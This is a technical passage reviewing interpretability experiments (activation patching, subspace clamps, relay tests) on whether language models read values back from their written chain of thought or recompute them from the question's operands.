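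The success rate is the share of problems in which the model writes the donor's digit, here 7. The unchanged rate is the share in which it still writes the recipient's digit, 5. The paper's appendix describes a low unchanged rate as a sign that the patch had no effect, but this must be a slip, since a low rate means the patch usually changed the model's output. The two rates need not add up to 100%. If the target is the final answer and a patch transfers only the donor's value of B, the model might write 1+7=8, which matches neither run's answer.

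### Which equation supplies the 5?

Kudo and colleagues ran these patches on 2,000 level 3 problems with three target tokens: the 5 in "B=5", the 5 in "A=1+5" and the 6 in "A=6". The table shows their results for the first two targets in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Patched equation | The 5 in "B=5" | The 5 in "A=1+5" |
|---|---|---|
| "B=2+3" in the question | almost no effect | almost no effect |
| "B=2+3" in the chain | changes the digit | no strong effect |
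| "B=5" in the chain | comes too late to test | changes the digit |

The entries are in words because the paper shows both rates only as heat maps, without numbers for the cells. The final answer followed the same pattern, depending strongly on the chain and only slightly on the question. Kudo and colleagues describe this as a recency bias, in which each step depends on the most recent equation that contains the information it requires.

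Under the heading "Memory vs. recomputation", they use the right-hand column to argue for read-back. If the model added 2 and 3 again when it wrote "A=1+5", patching "B=2+3" in the chain should change the 5. Only patching "B=5" had a strong effect, so they conclude the model probably relies on the result stored in the text.

The middle column provides a positive control. The patch to the chain's "B=2+3" did change the 5 in "B=5", so a faulty patch can't explain why it didn't change the next 5. The patch to the question has no such control in Qwen2.5-7B, because it had almost no effect on any of the three targets. The 2 and the 3 that the model restates in the chain would be a good control, since the model presumably copies them from the question.

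The other models mostly behaved similarly. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the models outside the Qwen family, however, the question weakly influenced the 5 in "B=5". Those models apparently use the question's operands as well as the chain's when they first compute B. This is separate from how they obtain B later, once the chain states it.

### Text or carried value?

Patching "B=5" replaces the hidden states of all its tokens, including the equals sign, whose state already holds what the model needs to write the 5. A later step could take the value from that state instead of from the written digit. The patch changes both, so its success alone doesn't show whether the model reads the digit back or uses the value carried at the equals sign.

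Patching the chain's "B=2+3" makes the model favour 7 at "B=", as the first target shows, but forced decoding puts a 5 there. The model then writes "A=1+5", so the written digit outweighs the 7 it had computed at the equals sign. This is good evidence that the model reads the value of B from the text, although the question's operands also supported 5, and the 7 carried in the model's state may still have had some influence.

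### What a failed patch leaves open

Patching "B=5" makes the written value conflict with the operands in the chain and in the question, which both still give 5. The model writes 7. As with the value edit to the text, this is strong evidence that the model reads the written value back when the sources conflict.

The failed patches are much weaker evidence. When an experimenter patches only the chain's operands, the written value is intact and still supports 5. Suppose that the written value, the chain's operands and the question's operands add $w$, $c$ and $q$ points to the score of the digit each one implies. The model then writes 7 under these conditions:

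| Patched equation | Written value | Chain's operands | Question's operands | Writes 7 if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B=5" | 7 | 5 | 5 | $w>c+q$ |
| "B=2+3" in the chain | 5 | 7 | 5 | $c>w+q$ |
| "B=2+3" in the question | 5 | 5 | 7 | $q>w+c$ |

No two of these conditions can hold at once. For example, adding the first two gives $0>2q$, which is impossible if $q$ is not negative. So at most one of the three patches can change the digit on any given problem, however many sources contribute. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit $w=5$ and $c=q=0$, which would mean the model uses only the written value. They fit $w=5$ and $c=q=2$ equally well, which would mean four of the nine points supporting a 5 in an ordinary run come from the operands.

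A backup route, which operates only when the written value is unusable, would be even harder to detect. With such a route, $c$ would be zero in every run with "B=5" intact, so patching the operands alone could not reveal it.

### Patching several sources at once

Changing both sets of operands together, while leaving "B=5" alone, would make the model write 7 if $c+q>w$. The patch to "B=5" succeeds under the reverse condition, so if the weights are fixed, exactly one of the two interventions should succeed (ties aside). If both succeeded or both failed, either another source must be contributing or the intervention must be changing the weights.

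An experimenter looking for a backup route would have to remove the written value without supplying another. One way is to replace the states of "B=5" with their average over many problems, so that they encode no particular digit, and then patch each set of operands in turn. A 7 after patching the chain's operands would show that the model can recompute the value, and a 7 after patching the question's operands would show that it can re-derive it. Neither result would show that the model does so when the written value is available.

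Kudo and colleagues did not patch combinations of equations, but a study from Brown University did something similar by editing text. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers using 256 chains in a fixed format. For 111+435, the central part reads:

"111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546"

The subtotal 511 appears twice before the model writes 541. Kang and colleagues changed one or both copies to 611 and counted how often the model wrote 641.

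| Edited text | Model writes 641 |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The model followed the written subtotal every time the copies agreed, even though the operands "111 + 400" were still in the chain and the original numbers were still in the question. Someone who edited only one copy at a time would have wrongly concluded that the model makes little use of the subtotal. This is a clear experimental demonstration of the voting problem that Gao raised for GPT-4.

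Kang and colleagues also tried the complement of the second edit, changing both statements of "111 + 400" and the first 511 but leaving the second 511 intact. The model wrote 641 in 19.5% of cases. If a fixed weighting of these parts of the chain determined the output, the success rates of the two edits would add up to 100%, because one edit would succeed wherever the other failed. They add up to only 40.6%. Kang and colleagues infer that when the copies disagree, the model usually relies on a third source, probably the two numbers in the question. They call this a clear case of justifying an answer already known. However, this finding applies only to chains that contradict themselves, and the 100% result suggests that the same model reads the subtotal back when the chain is consistent.

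### What stays original below the patch

A patch to a band of layers also leaves some of the original information in place. Suppose the experimenter replaces the states of "B=5" after layers 9 to 12. Because attention in each layer works on the previous layer's states, the cache entries for "B=5" are then a mixture:

- In layers 1 to 9, they still come from the recipient's 5.
- In layers 10 to 13, they come from the donor's 7.
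- From layer 14 upwards, the recipient run computes them from the donor's states and whatever attention adds from its own text.

A later token that reads the value in layer 9 or below still gets 5, and it can keep that 5 in its own hidden state. A patch in the middle layers can fail because a later token has already copied the original value. A patch in the lowest band leaves the fewest original entries and comes closest to changing the text itself. Kudo and colleagues patched every band separately, so the remaining original entries alone probably don't explain why the operands had no strong effect.

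Kang and colleagues found that the effect of a patch can depend heavily on the layer. They changed the second 511 by patching its hidden state at one layer at a time. The model mostly wrote 641 when they patched any layer from 5 to 19, and mostly kept to 541 when they patched an earlier or later one. The late failures are unsurprising, since few layers remain in which another token could read the new value. To explain the early failures, they propose that the model uses its first few layers to detect a mismatch and then relies less on the edited number.

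In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether patching the middle layers worked only because the lower cache entries were unchanged. They patched every layer up to a given one, which changes the lower entries too. The pattern was very similar, which counts against that explanation. They conclude that something in the edited token's own hidden state marks it as suspect at around layer 4 or 5. A patch above that point overwrites the mark with states from a donor run in which nothing was wrong.

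This may also help explain why patching "B=5" worked so well for Kudo and colleagues. The donor's states come from a run in which "B=7" correctly follows "B=3+4", so they contain no trace of a contradiction. Editing the written 5 to a 7, by contrast, would make the model process the contradiction from the first layer.

Kudo and colleagues also say they can't fully rule out noise in their patches, because hidden states carry mixed information. A patch at "B=7" may transfer more than the 7, such as the variable's letter or something about the donor's first equation. Such noise would more easily explain a failed patch than a successful one, since a random disturbance would rarely make the model write exactly the donor's digit.

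### When the intervention changes the route

Kang and colleagues mainly claim that an intervention can change the process it is meant to measure. In their most direct test, they recorded which tokens the model attended to on 20 other addition problems, then forced it to use those attention patterns while it processed a chain with an edited 511. The patterns came either from runs with an intact chain or from runs with the same kind of edit.

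| Attention pattern | Model writes the value the edit implies |
|---|---|
| Free to adapt | 21.1% |
| From edited runs | 14.7% |
| From intact runs | 73.3% |

The middle row controls for the possibility that forcing any pattern from another problem confuses the model. Patterns from edited runs didn't raise the rate at all. The contrast suggests that the model normally attends to the second 511 and shifts its attention elsewhere when the number doesn't fit. If so, an ordinary edit greatly understates how much the model reads back.

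When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after an error, it acknowledged and corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations that two annotators labelled by hand. This result doesn't show which source the model used for the correction.

Forcing an attention pattern is itself an intervention, so the 73.3% does not measure ordinary use either. The method also worked unevenly across the chain. At one step, patterns from edited runs made the model write seemingly random numbers. At another, patterns from intact runs lowered the rate instead of raising it. The researchers suspect that the forced patterns damaged mechanisms the model needed there. The results come from simple addition and mostly from one step, so it is unclear how often such shifts occur elsewhere.

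Attempts to find the mark were inconclusive. At layer 12, Kang and colleagues subtracted a hidden-state direction that earlier work had linked to backtracking. This raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and intact states did not point in that direction, so the model may not normally mark errors this way.

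Kang and colleagues cite *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper by McGrath and others, as an example of self-repair, in which disabling one pathway in a network causes others to compensate. In that earlier work, the replacement did much the same job as the original. Kang and colleagues argue that their case is different because the new route changes whether the chain describes the computation, and because a small error is enough to trigger it.

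In the argument from Kudo and colleagues, compensation can explain a failed patch more easily than a successful one. It tends to preserve the original output, so a patch can fail even when the output depends on the patched states. It can't easily explain why a patch to "B=5" succeeds, since a model that compensated would have gone back to the operands and written 5. A success can still be false, however, because a patch can activate a dormant pathway that plays no part in ordinary runs, as shown in work by Makelov and others that Kang and colleagues cite. That seems less likely when the donor's states come from an ordinary run of the same task, but the patched run still combines states that never occur together naturally.

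### Avoiding changes to the numbers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) avoid editing numbers and operators because this may disturb the reasoning process as well as its content. Their donor and recipient runs use the same question, but a worked example in the donor run leads the model to write a chain, while the example in the recipient run leads it to answer at once. They take the outputs of attention heads at the chain's tokens and insert them where the recipient run is about to give its answer.

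Dura and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short maths word problems. Inserting the output of a single head made no meaningful difference, but inserting the outputs of a selected set of heads moved the answer distribution clearly towards the one the model gives after writing a chain. Randomly generated activations did not produce this shift. Outputs from a different question's chain produced a weaker shift, so some of the transferred information was not specific to the problem.

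The control using random activations gave a less clear result when the researchers switched heads off. With all heads on, the model solved 21 of the 32 problems with a chain. It solved none without the heads selected using real activations, 4 without those selected by the same criterion using random activations, and 12 without a randomly chosen set. With so few problems, the difference between none and 4 could be due to chance.

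The design avoids a conflict between numbers, but it can't be used to tell whether the model reads a value back from the chain or recomputes it. The recipient run has no chain to read, and the transferred outputs may contain a copied value, a recomputed value or the finished answer.

One of their measures would be useful in the study by Kudo and colleagues, though. Let $M$ be the lead of the correct answer's first token over the highest-scoring alternative, as in the measure by Ye and colleagues. Dura and colleagues calculate how much of the difference between the two runs a patch recovers:

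$$\text{MRR}=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{no chain}}}{M_{\text{chain}}-M_{\text{no chain}}}$$

A measure based on scores can detect an influence too weak to change the output. In the voting example with $w=5$ and $c=q=2$, the 5 starts nine points ahead of the 7. Patching the chain's operands moves two points from the 5 to the 7, which reduces the lead to five but leaves the output the same. If the model used only the written value, the patch wouldn't change the lead. Recording the scores would therefore distinguish these two cases, which the success rate can't, but it wouldn't reveal a backup route that operates only when the written value is missing.

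## Separating a carried value from copies of its operands

Patching a whole equation replaces everything in its hidden states, so it can't separate a finished result from the numbers that went into it. Suppose the recipient's question contains "B=2+3", the donor's contains "B=2+4", and an experimenter replaces the hidden state at the equation's last token. If the model then writes 6 for B, the patch may have supplied a carried 6. But the last token is the second operand, so the patch also replaced a 3 with a 4, and the model would get the same 6 by adding 2 and 4 later.

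In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Merin tried to separate these two explanations in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the interventions replace only part of a hidden state. Others replace whole states, but at tokens that don't contain an operand.

### Removing the copy before replacing the value

A *clamp* is a patch that replaces only the part of a hidden state lying along chosen directions. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, $h$ is the recipient's state and $h'$ the donor's, then

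$$h_{\text{new}}=h+UU^\top(h'-h).$$

For example, if $h=(4,1)$, $h'=(7,9)$ and the chosen direction is the first axis, the new state is $(7,1)$.

To find the directions for B, Merin averages the saved states of all problems with the same value of B and takes the directions along which these averages differ. But those directions also capture information about the operands. Suppose for simplicity that the state contains only copies of the two operands, $(d_1,d_2)$, each between 1 and 3, which the model has not yet added. Every problem with B=2 has the state $(1,1)$, every problem with B=6 has $(3,3)$, and the averages for the values in between fall on the same diagonal. Clamping "2+1" to "2+3" along this diagonal changes the state from $(2,1)$ to $(3,2)$. A later step that adds the two numbers gets 5, which is the donor's B, so the state seems to have carried the sum even though it contained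 only the operands.

The remedy is to remove from B's directions any overlap with the copied operand's directions, here $(0,1)$. This reduces the diagonal to $(1,0)$, along which both problems have the value 2. The clamp then changes nothing, so the model still gets 3.

If the state held the sum as a third number, B's direction would be $(1,1,2)$, and removing the copy would leave $(1,0,2)$. The clamp would still move the stored sum from 3 to 4.6, most of the way to the donor's 5.

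Each clamp needs two comparisons. Replacing the same number of random directions shows how often the output changes just because part of the state came from another problem. Replacing the whole state, the positive control, shows whether the model uses anything at that position. Merin calls a value used if the clamp's success rate exceeds the random one by at least 10 percentage points and the confidence interval lies above zero. A value is unused if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points, and results in between are unclear. If the whole-state patch fails, the clamp can't be scored as a test of B in particular.

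The whole-state patch also guards against an artefact demonstrated in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). Suppose the first coordinate of a state differs between two runs but has no effect on later computation, and the second is 0 in both runs but would change the output if it were nonzero. Let the recipient be $(-1,0)$ and the donor $(1,0)$. Clamping the recipient's component along the diagonal to the donor's value gives $(0,1)$, which changes the output because the second coordinate is no longer 0. Replacing the whole state gives $(1,0)$, which has no effect. A clamp that succeeds where the whole-state patch fails has therefore probably activated a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues found the artefact in MLP activations, and they argue that patches to the hidden states between layers, which Merin uses, are less prone to it.

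### Clamping a value that the model has written

Merin first tested the clamp on the short chain format, "b = 5, a = 6", where B's value certainly passes through known positions. Clamping B's directions one token before the model wrote B made it write the donor's B in 61% of pairs, while clamping random directions never did.

The second test clamped B at its written digit and recorded A, which the model writes four tokens later. In 81% of pairs, A changed to the value that the donor's B implies, compared with 89% for the whole state and none for random directions. The rate was only 63% on problems of the form A=0+B, where the model can copy B, so copying doesn't explain the overall result. In most of the successful cases, the model must have added the clamped value to another number.

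Merin describes both results as close to guaranteed, since B is the next token in the first test and the token itself in the second. The state of a written 5 certainly contains a 5, but the model isn't certain to use it, because the question still contains everything needed to work out A. The 81% is therefore evidence of read-back as well as a check on the clamp. Like the successful patches by Kudo and colleagues, it doesn't rule out a contribution from the question's operands.

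Replacing the whole state of the written digit at every layer changed A in 90% of pairs. Replacing it only from layer 12 onwards, which left the original digit in the first eleven layers, changed A in 89%. So the step that computes A evidently takes B from the middle or upper layers.

### A country that the model never writes

Merin also tested the clamp on a harder target, a value that the model uses but never writes. The test used *two-hop recall*, in which the model must recall one fact to find another. The prompts had the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". If X is Lyon, the model has to get from Lyon to France and then from France to Paris, but only Paris appears in its output.

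The test used 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model had matched every city to the right country and capital. Merin first found where the model uses the country by patching whole states, which doesn't depend on any choice of directions. Then, having removed the city name's directions, Merin clamped the country's directions after layers 8, 12 and 16.

| Position | Country readable | Whole state replaced: answer follows the donor | Country's directions clamped: answer follows the donor |
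|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city's name | 94–96% from layer 8 | 85% | 79% |
| Last token of the prompt | 92–100% from layer 12 | 0% | 0% |

With Munich as the donor in the Lyon example, clamping at the city's token would change the answer from Paris to Berlin. Clamping the directions of the city's name had no effect, and swapping one city for another in the same country changed no more answers than random directions did. States from prompts about people's birth countries also worked as donors, though less well, changing the answer in 52% of cases. That suggests the directions encode the country rather than some feature of city names.

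The bottom row matters more for probing. A simple readout identifies the country at the last token of the prompt almost perfectly, yet replacing the entire state there changed no answers. In pilot runs, single-layer patches at this token had almost no effect up to layer 20, while patches at the city's token still changed more than half of the answers at that depth. The model apparently draws the information it needs from the city's token in later layers and does not use the country already encoded at the last token.

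The clamp's 0% at the last token shows only that it doesn't produce false effects through dormant directions, because the whole-state patch fails there too. The test at the city's token is also easier than most arithmetic cases. A city's name carries little information about its country, so removing the name's directions left 99% of the country's, whereas a sum overlaps much more with copies of its operands.

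### Another readable value without an effect

A separate experiment on a small transformer found the same split between what a state contains and what later steps use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer models to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. (This $B$ is a base, not the variable in the running example.) For the digit in position $D$, counting from zero on the right, the answer is

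$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

With $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the quotient $N/B^D$ is 15.9, rounding down gives 15, and the answer is 15. The models got 99.83% of new combinations of $N$ and $B$ right. A linear probe at the token for $D$ recovered the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, so the models appeared to compute the quotient there and carry it forward to the answer.

To test this, Darade and Thorat changed only what the answer's tokens receive through attention from the token for $D$, taking the replacement from a donor that differed in one of the three inputs. For example, a donor with $N=100$ and the same $B$ and $D$ has a quotient of 6.25, so the model should write 6 if its answer depends on the quotient from that token. Donors that differed in $N$ or $B$ never altered an answer. When the donor differed in $D$, the model gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of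 cases. The answer's tokens therefore took only $D$ from that token's state, which also contained the quotient.

These models are tiny and were trained only on this task, so the result shows that this is possible but not how common it is in language models. Probes for the quotient scored fairly high even on untrained versions of the same networks, which is another reason not to infer a computation from a probe.

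### How much the projection can hide

Removing copies of the operands can also remove part of the carried value. Merin measured this risk in five small transformers trained on a task with a known intermediate result. In each prompt, the model added or subtracted two numbers, passed over six filler tokens, and then combined a coded form of the result with a third number. The intermediate result never appeared in the text, but an independent search located it at the semicolon after the first two numbers, eight tokens before the answer.

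The standard clamp for these models detected the intermediate there in all five. It did not detect the intermediate in control models whose task didn't need it. A probe could still read the value at the filler tokens, where clamping it had no effect.

Merin then used the stricter projection from the arithmetic tests. Removing one operand's directions left 55–67% of the intermediate's directions, and the clamp still detected the intermediate in all five models. Removing both operands' directions left 26–44%, and the clamp detected the intermediate in three models. In a fourth, the clamp with this projection did not detect the intermediate, although a clamp without the projection changed the answer in 97% of pairs. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a value if the projection has removed most of that value's directions.

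### Two chain formats, two sources of operands

Merin applied these tools to Kudo and colleagues' level 3 task to find out what the model takes from the question when it first writes B. The most revealing comparison is between the long chain format, which restates "B=2+3" before giving B's value, and the short format, which doesn't restate the equation.

In the long format, replacing the whole state from layer 12 onwards never changed the B that the model wrote, either at the end of the question's equation for B or at the last token of the prompt. In the short format, replacing the state at the end of the equation changed B to the donor's value in 96% of pairs.

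The long-format result comes from an unregistered check of only 40 pairs, so the true rate could be as high as about 7%, but the difference from 96% is far too large to be chance. Kudo and colleagues had no positive control for their patches to the question in Qwen2.5-7B. The short-format result provides one, because it shows that a patch there can work, at least from layer 12 onwards and at the equation's last token.

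The simplest explanation is that the model adds the operands when it writes B, taking them from the chain if it contains "B=2+3" and from the question otherwise. The patches leave the first eleven layers unchanged, so the model could still take something from the question's equation in those layers, but it doesn't need to when the chain restates the operands.

The 96% alone doesn't show whether the model retrieved an operand or a finished sum. The clamp was meant to distinguish the two, and the first row below gives the result. The other two rows cover direct answers without a chain, which the next part explains. All three rows concern the last token of the question's equation for B, and success means the model wrote the value predicted from the donor.

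| Setting | Whole state | Second operand's copy | B's directions, copy removed | Share of B's directions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chain: B | 96% | 96% | 2% | 75–85% |
| No chain, first design: A | 86% | 83% | 1% | 35–54% |
| No chain, equal answers: A | 87% | 88% | 4% | 85% |

In the short format, replacing only the copied operand had as much effect as replacing everything. With "B=2+3" as the recipient and "B=2+4" as the donor, the model evidently added the 4 from the patched state to the 2 from its own token. Clamping B's directions without first removing the copy changed the written B in 30% of pairs, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a carried sum. Removing the copy first reduced the rate to 2%.

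That 2% is slightly above the rate for random directions, and Merin classifies it as unclear, so a weak contribution from a carried sum remains possible. The clamp still worked in the small models, where the projection left less of the intermediate's directions than it left of B's, so the method is less likely to have missed a strong contribution. But the sum might lie outside the span of the group averages, or at a token that nobody patched.

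For the short format, these results suggest that the model computes B from the question's operands as it writes the digit, then takes B from that digit to compute A. The first step resembles prompt re-derivation, except that there is no earlier written value to derive again. The second step is read-back. In the long format, the operands for the first step come from the chain. The results don't rule out that the model also had some form of B before it began to write.

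### Why equal answers isolate a carried sum

A model that has to give A immediately can't write B down first, so it must either work B out internally or find A some other way. This makes direct answers a good place to look for a carried value. Merin first used the same clamp as before, but within each family of problems the answer determined B, so the directions for B and the answer overlapped. Removing both the copy's and the answer's directions left only 35–54% of B's directions, and the clamp is unreliable in that range.

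The next design paired problems that have different values of B but the same answer. Here is one such pair, made up to fit the rules of the experiment:

| | Question | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "A=1+B, B=3+2; A=?" | 5 | 6 |
| Donor | "A=2+B, B=3+1; A=?" | 4 | 6 |

Suppose an intervention transfers only the donor's value of B, which is 4. The recipient still has its own 1 in "A=1+B", so it should answer 1+4=5. Neither problem has 5 as its answer, so the model can't produce it by copying the donor's finished answer.

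The other possibilities lead to different digits:

| What the model takes from the donor | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1+5 | 6 |
| B | 1+4 | 5 |
| The second operand of B | 1+(3+1) | 5 |
| The finished answer | none needed | 6 |
| The 2 in "A=2+B" | 2+5 | 7 |
| Both that 2 and B | 2+4 | 6 |

A 5 can come from the donor's B or from its second operand, so the design separates B from the answer but not from a copied operand. Merin therefore applied the clamp, with the copies removed, at the end of B's equation. The last row of the earlier table shows the results: the whole state and the copied operand each produced the predicted answer in almost 90% of pairs, while B's own directions did so in 4%.

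### Patching the tokens in between

The clamp always leaves some doubt about whether the right directions were chosen. The *relay tests* avoid this problem by replacing whole states at the tokens between B's equation and the model's answer.

There are five of these tokens. Three are the semicolon, the variable's letter and the question mark at the end of the question. The other two are the letter and the equals sign in the line that the model completes. A space follows the equals sign as a separate token in Qwen2.5, and the model predicts the answer's digit from the state at that space. Merin replaced the states of all five tokens after every layer from 1 to 27, so that anything stored in them came from the donor.

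If the model adds 3 and 2 while reading the question and stores the 5 at one of the five tokens for later, the patch replaces it with the donor's 4 and the model answers 5. If the model takes the operands from their own tokens when it needs them, the patch has no effect. The five tokens contain no operand, so the patch can remove a copy of one only if the model has moved it there, and the predicted answer is then also 5. If the patch doesn't change the answer to 5, that is therefore evidence against both a carried sum and a separately carried operand.

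Merin ran the test on 1,000 pairs that differ in B's second operand, like the one above, and on 1,000 that differ in B's first operand. In both sets, the two problems in each pair also had different numbers in A's equation, so that both had the same answer. The model had answered every problem correctly. The table includes a second version of the experiment, described below, in which the answers differ.

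| Replaced tokens | Equal answers, first operand differs | Equal answers, second operand differs | Different answers, first operand differs | Different answers, second operand differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tokens in between | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| The operand that differs | 90% | 88% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| The other operand of B | 6% | 1% | 7% | 0% |

In pairs with equal answers, replacing the five tokens produced the predicted answer at most 0.3% of the time, and the model kept its original answer more than 99% of the time. The same kind of patch at the operand's own token worked in about 90% of pairs, so the method can change the answer. The five tokens therefore do not carry B on its own. Merin set the rule for this conclusion in advance, but after a pilot on other pairs had shown where the patches worked.

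The five tokens include the last token of the prompt, where a probe like the one used by Kudo and colleagues identified B in up to 58% of these direct-answer problems, compared with the 20% it would get by always choosing the most common value. Yet replacing the state at that token had essentially no effect. As with the country in the recall test, the value was partly readable at a token that the model didn't use.

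The bottom row tests whether B's equation carries the sum at its last token, which the relay patch doesn't change. Take the recipient "A=1+B, B=3+2" and the donor "A=2+B, B=2+2", which again both have the answer 6. The last token of B's equation is a 2 in both, so replacing its state doesn't swap in a different operand. If that state contained the sum and the model used it, the model should answer 1+4=5. The model gave the predicted answer in 6% of pairs of this kind. So information that depends on the first operand reaches the answer through that token, but only in a small minority of cases, and it could be a copy of the first operand instead of the sum.

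### A weak effect with different answers

Pairs with equal answers can't reveal every kind of carried value. If the five tokens held the finished answer, the patch would replace a 6 with another 6. If they held B and the number from A's equation, it would replace 1+5 with 2+4, which also leaves the answer at 6.

Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that have the same number in A's equation but different answers, such as "A=1+B, B=3+2" and "A=1+B, B=3+1", where A is 6 in the first and 5 in the second. A carried B, a carried operand and a finished answer would now all make the model write 5. It did so in about 8% of pairs. The rule set in advance required at least 10% for a positive result, and the confidence intervals run from about 6% to just over 10%, so the preprint calls the result unclear, although the effect is clearly above zero.

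A later analysis, which had no rule set in advance, found most of the effect at the equals sign just before the answer. Patching that token alone changed the answer in 5–6% of pairs, while patching the other four together changed it in 1–2%. Patching all five tokens after a single layer had little effect at the tested layers before layer 20.

This suggests that the model begins to form the result just before it answers, rather than computing it while reading the equations. The equals sign belongs to the line that the model completes, so it is already part of the output in Kudo and colleagues' terms. But the equals sign token might contain copies of the operands, stored together with the number from A's equation, instead of an answer. Those copies would produce the same pattern in both versions of the test.

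### Direct answers use the operands late

If the model doesn't carry B forward, it has to combine all three numbers near the end. To find out when this happens, Merin replaced a state after one layer only. In the pairs with equal answers, replacing the state at the first operand's token gave the predicted answer in 70% of cases after layer 22, but in 2% after layer 23. For the second operand, the rate fell from 40% to 1%. The last five of the model's 28 layers therefore seem to use almost no information from the operands' own tokens.

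The opposite happens at the space before the answer. In the pairs with different answers, replacing the space's state after layer 22 gave the donor's answer in 13% or 45% of cases, depending on which operand differed. After layer 23, the figures were 76% and 95%. The information needed for the answer thus moves from the operands' tokens to the final token within a few layers.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a different method. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers, such as 42+20-15, and restricted how information could move between tokens. For nearly half of the model's 32 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over other problems that had the same token in the same position. Each state then reflected its own token's number but none of the others. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the others.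 After that, it could attend only to itself and to the special token that starts every text.

This stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the A+B+C problems that the full model had solved. No earlier token could have stored A+B, because none received both operands. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the calculation needs no partial sum at an earlier position. Strictly, their experiment shows that the model can manage without one. Merin's patches complement it by testing whether the model uses one in an otherwise normal run.

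The restricted model's performance varied by problem type. It solved only 31% of the A-B+C problems that the full Llama-3-8B got right, though the full model also did poorly on A-B+C overall. The later Llama-3.1-8B did well on this problem type under the same restrictions.

Late use of the operands doesn't show that the model performs two additions in its last few layers. Merin's relay tests use single digits, with a second operand no larger than the first and the two adding up to at most 7. The model could have memorised the answers to so few combinations, in which case it would go from the three digits straight to A without forming B. Memorisation would be less plausible with larger numbers, but the relay tests have so far covered only this small set of problems in one model. In two-hop recall, by contrast, the same model uses the country at the city's token from layer 4 onwards, so whether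 a model prepares an intermediate value early may depend on the kind of task.

### The same test with a chain

The relay results apply to direct answers. Merin states that when the model writes a chain of thought, the tests can't show whether it held B before the chain. The operation swap gave unclear results before the chain, and the clamp could not be scored at the last prompt token because replacing the whole state there did not change the B that the model wrote.

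A relay test would be feasible for the short format. The tokens between the question's equation and the digit in "b = 5" contain neither an operand nor a written value, so an experimenter could replace all their states at once and see whether the model writes the donor's B. In the long format, the intervening tokens include the restated "B=2+3". Replacing their states would also replace the copied operands, so the experiment could not separate a carried value from copies of its operands.

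## What the stored states of a written token contain

Once the chain contains "B=5", a later step may use only the fact that the token is a 5, or it may also use other information that the model computed and left in the states stored at that position, such as which variable the 5 belongs to or whether it agrees with "B=2+3".

In the first layer, the keys and values stored for a written 5 depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer onwards, they also depend on the earlier text. Two 5s at the same position in different texts therefore have identical entries in the first layer, but their entries can differ in every later layer.

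The extra information can be specific. *MEMENTO* (2026) studies models that summarize blocks of text, after which the software deletes the blocks from the cache. In one test, a block contained a passcode that its summary omitted. A probe still identified the passcode's digits from the summary's keys and values with 60–70% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe doesn't show that the model used this information.

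### Replacing the token or its states

Interventions at the written 5 test different claims, depending on what they replace:

| Intervention at the 5 in "B=5" | Digit | Other stored information | A changed output shows that the later step depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the text to "B=7" | becomes 7 | the model computes it from the edited text | what is written there |
| Insert states from a run with "B=3+4, B=7" | becomes 7 | comes from the donor | the states there, which include the digit |
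| Insert states from a run with "B=1+4, B=5" | stays 5 | comes from the donor | something other than the digit |

Kang and colleagues' subtotals show how far the first two can differ. The model followed a 611 patched into a middle layer far more often than a 611 edited into the text. The digits were the same, so other information in the states must have caused the difference.

The third intervention is the cleanest test of that other information. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) used a version of it on prompts in which changing one token of a rule reverses the correct conclusion. The experiment replaced the states of later tokens with those from a run with the opposite rule. The wording at those tokens was the same in both runs, but the replacement carried over nearly all of the change in the conclusion. Replacing the states of the changed rule token carried over none of it. In these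 prompts, the models had evidently worked out the conclusion while reading and stored it at later tokens, then used it from there to make the decision. The result held in four model families, though it concerns a conclusion with two possible values, not a number.

### A record that works as an address

Numbers seem to behave differently. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) tested what a model stores when it reads an operation, and how much of that it uses. In their boxes task, the prompt lists the item in each box (e.g. "Box F has the needle") and then gives an instruction, such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B." The model must then complete "Box F contains:".

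The instruction names two boxes but no item. Its stored states could nevertheless contain the items, because the model computed them after processing the descriptions. To find out, Wu and Shomali split the model into two parts:

- The *writer* is the original model with frozen weights. It processes the prompt and fills the cache.
- The *reader* is the same model at the positions of the question and the answer, with a small set of additional trainable weights. It can attend to the instruction but not to the descriptions.

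Training changes only the reader, so it can't add information to the cache. Any information about the items that the trained reader recovers must come from what the frozen writer stored at the instruction's tokens.

Across three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the reader named the right item in at most 6% of cases before training and in 75–100% after. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, with the descriptions visible, never raised accuracy above 25%. The information was therefore already in the cache, but the unmodified model could hardly use it to answer.

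In a second task, written as code, Llama-3.1-8B does use the stored states of an operation without any training as a reader. The recipient problem assigns a=14, b=18, c=20 and d=11, then runs "a = b + 1", which gives 19. The donor problem has the same assignments but runs "a = c + 1", which gives 21. When Wu and Shomali inserted the donor's states for the operation into the recipient, the model answered 21 in 64% of cases, compared with 1% without the transplant.

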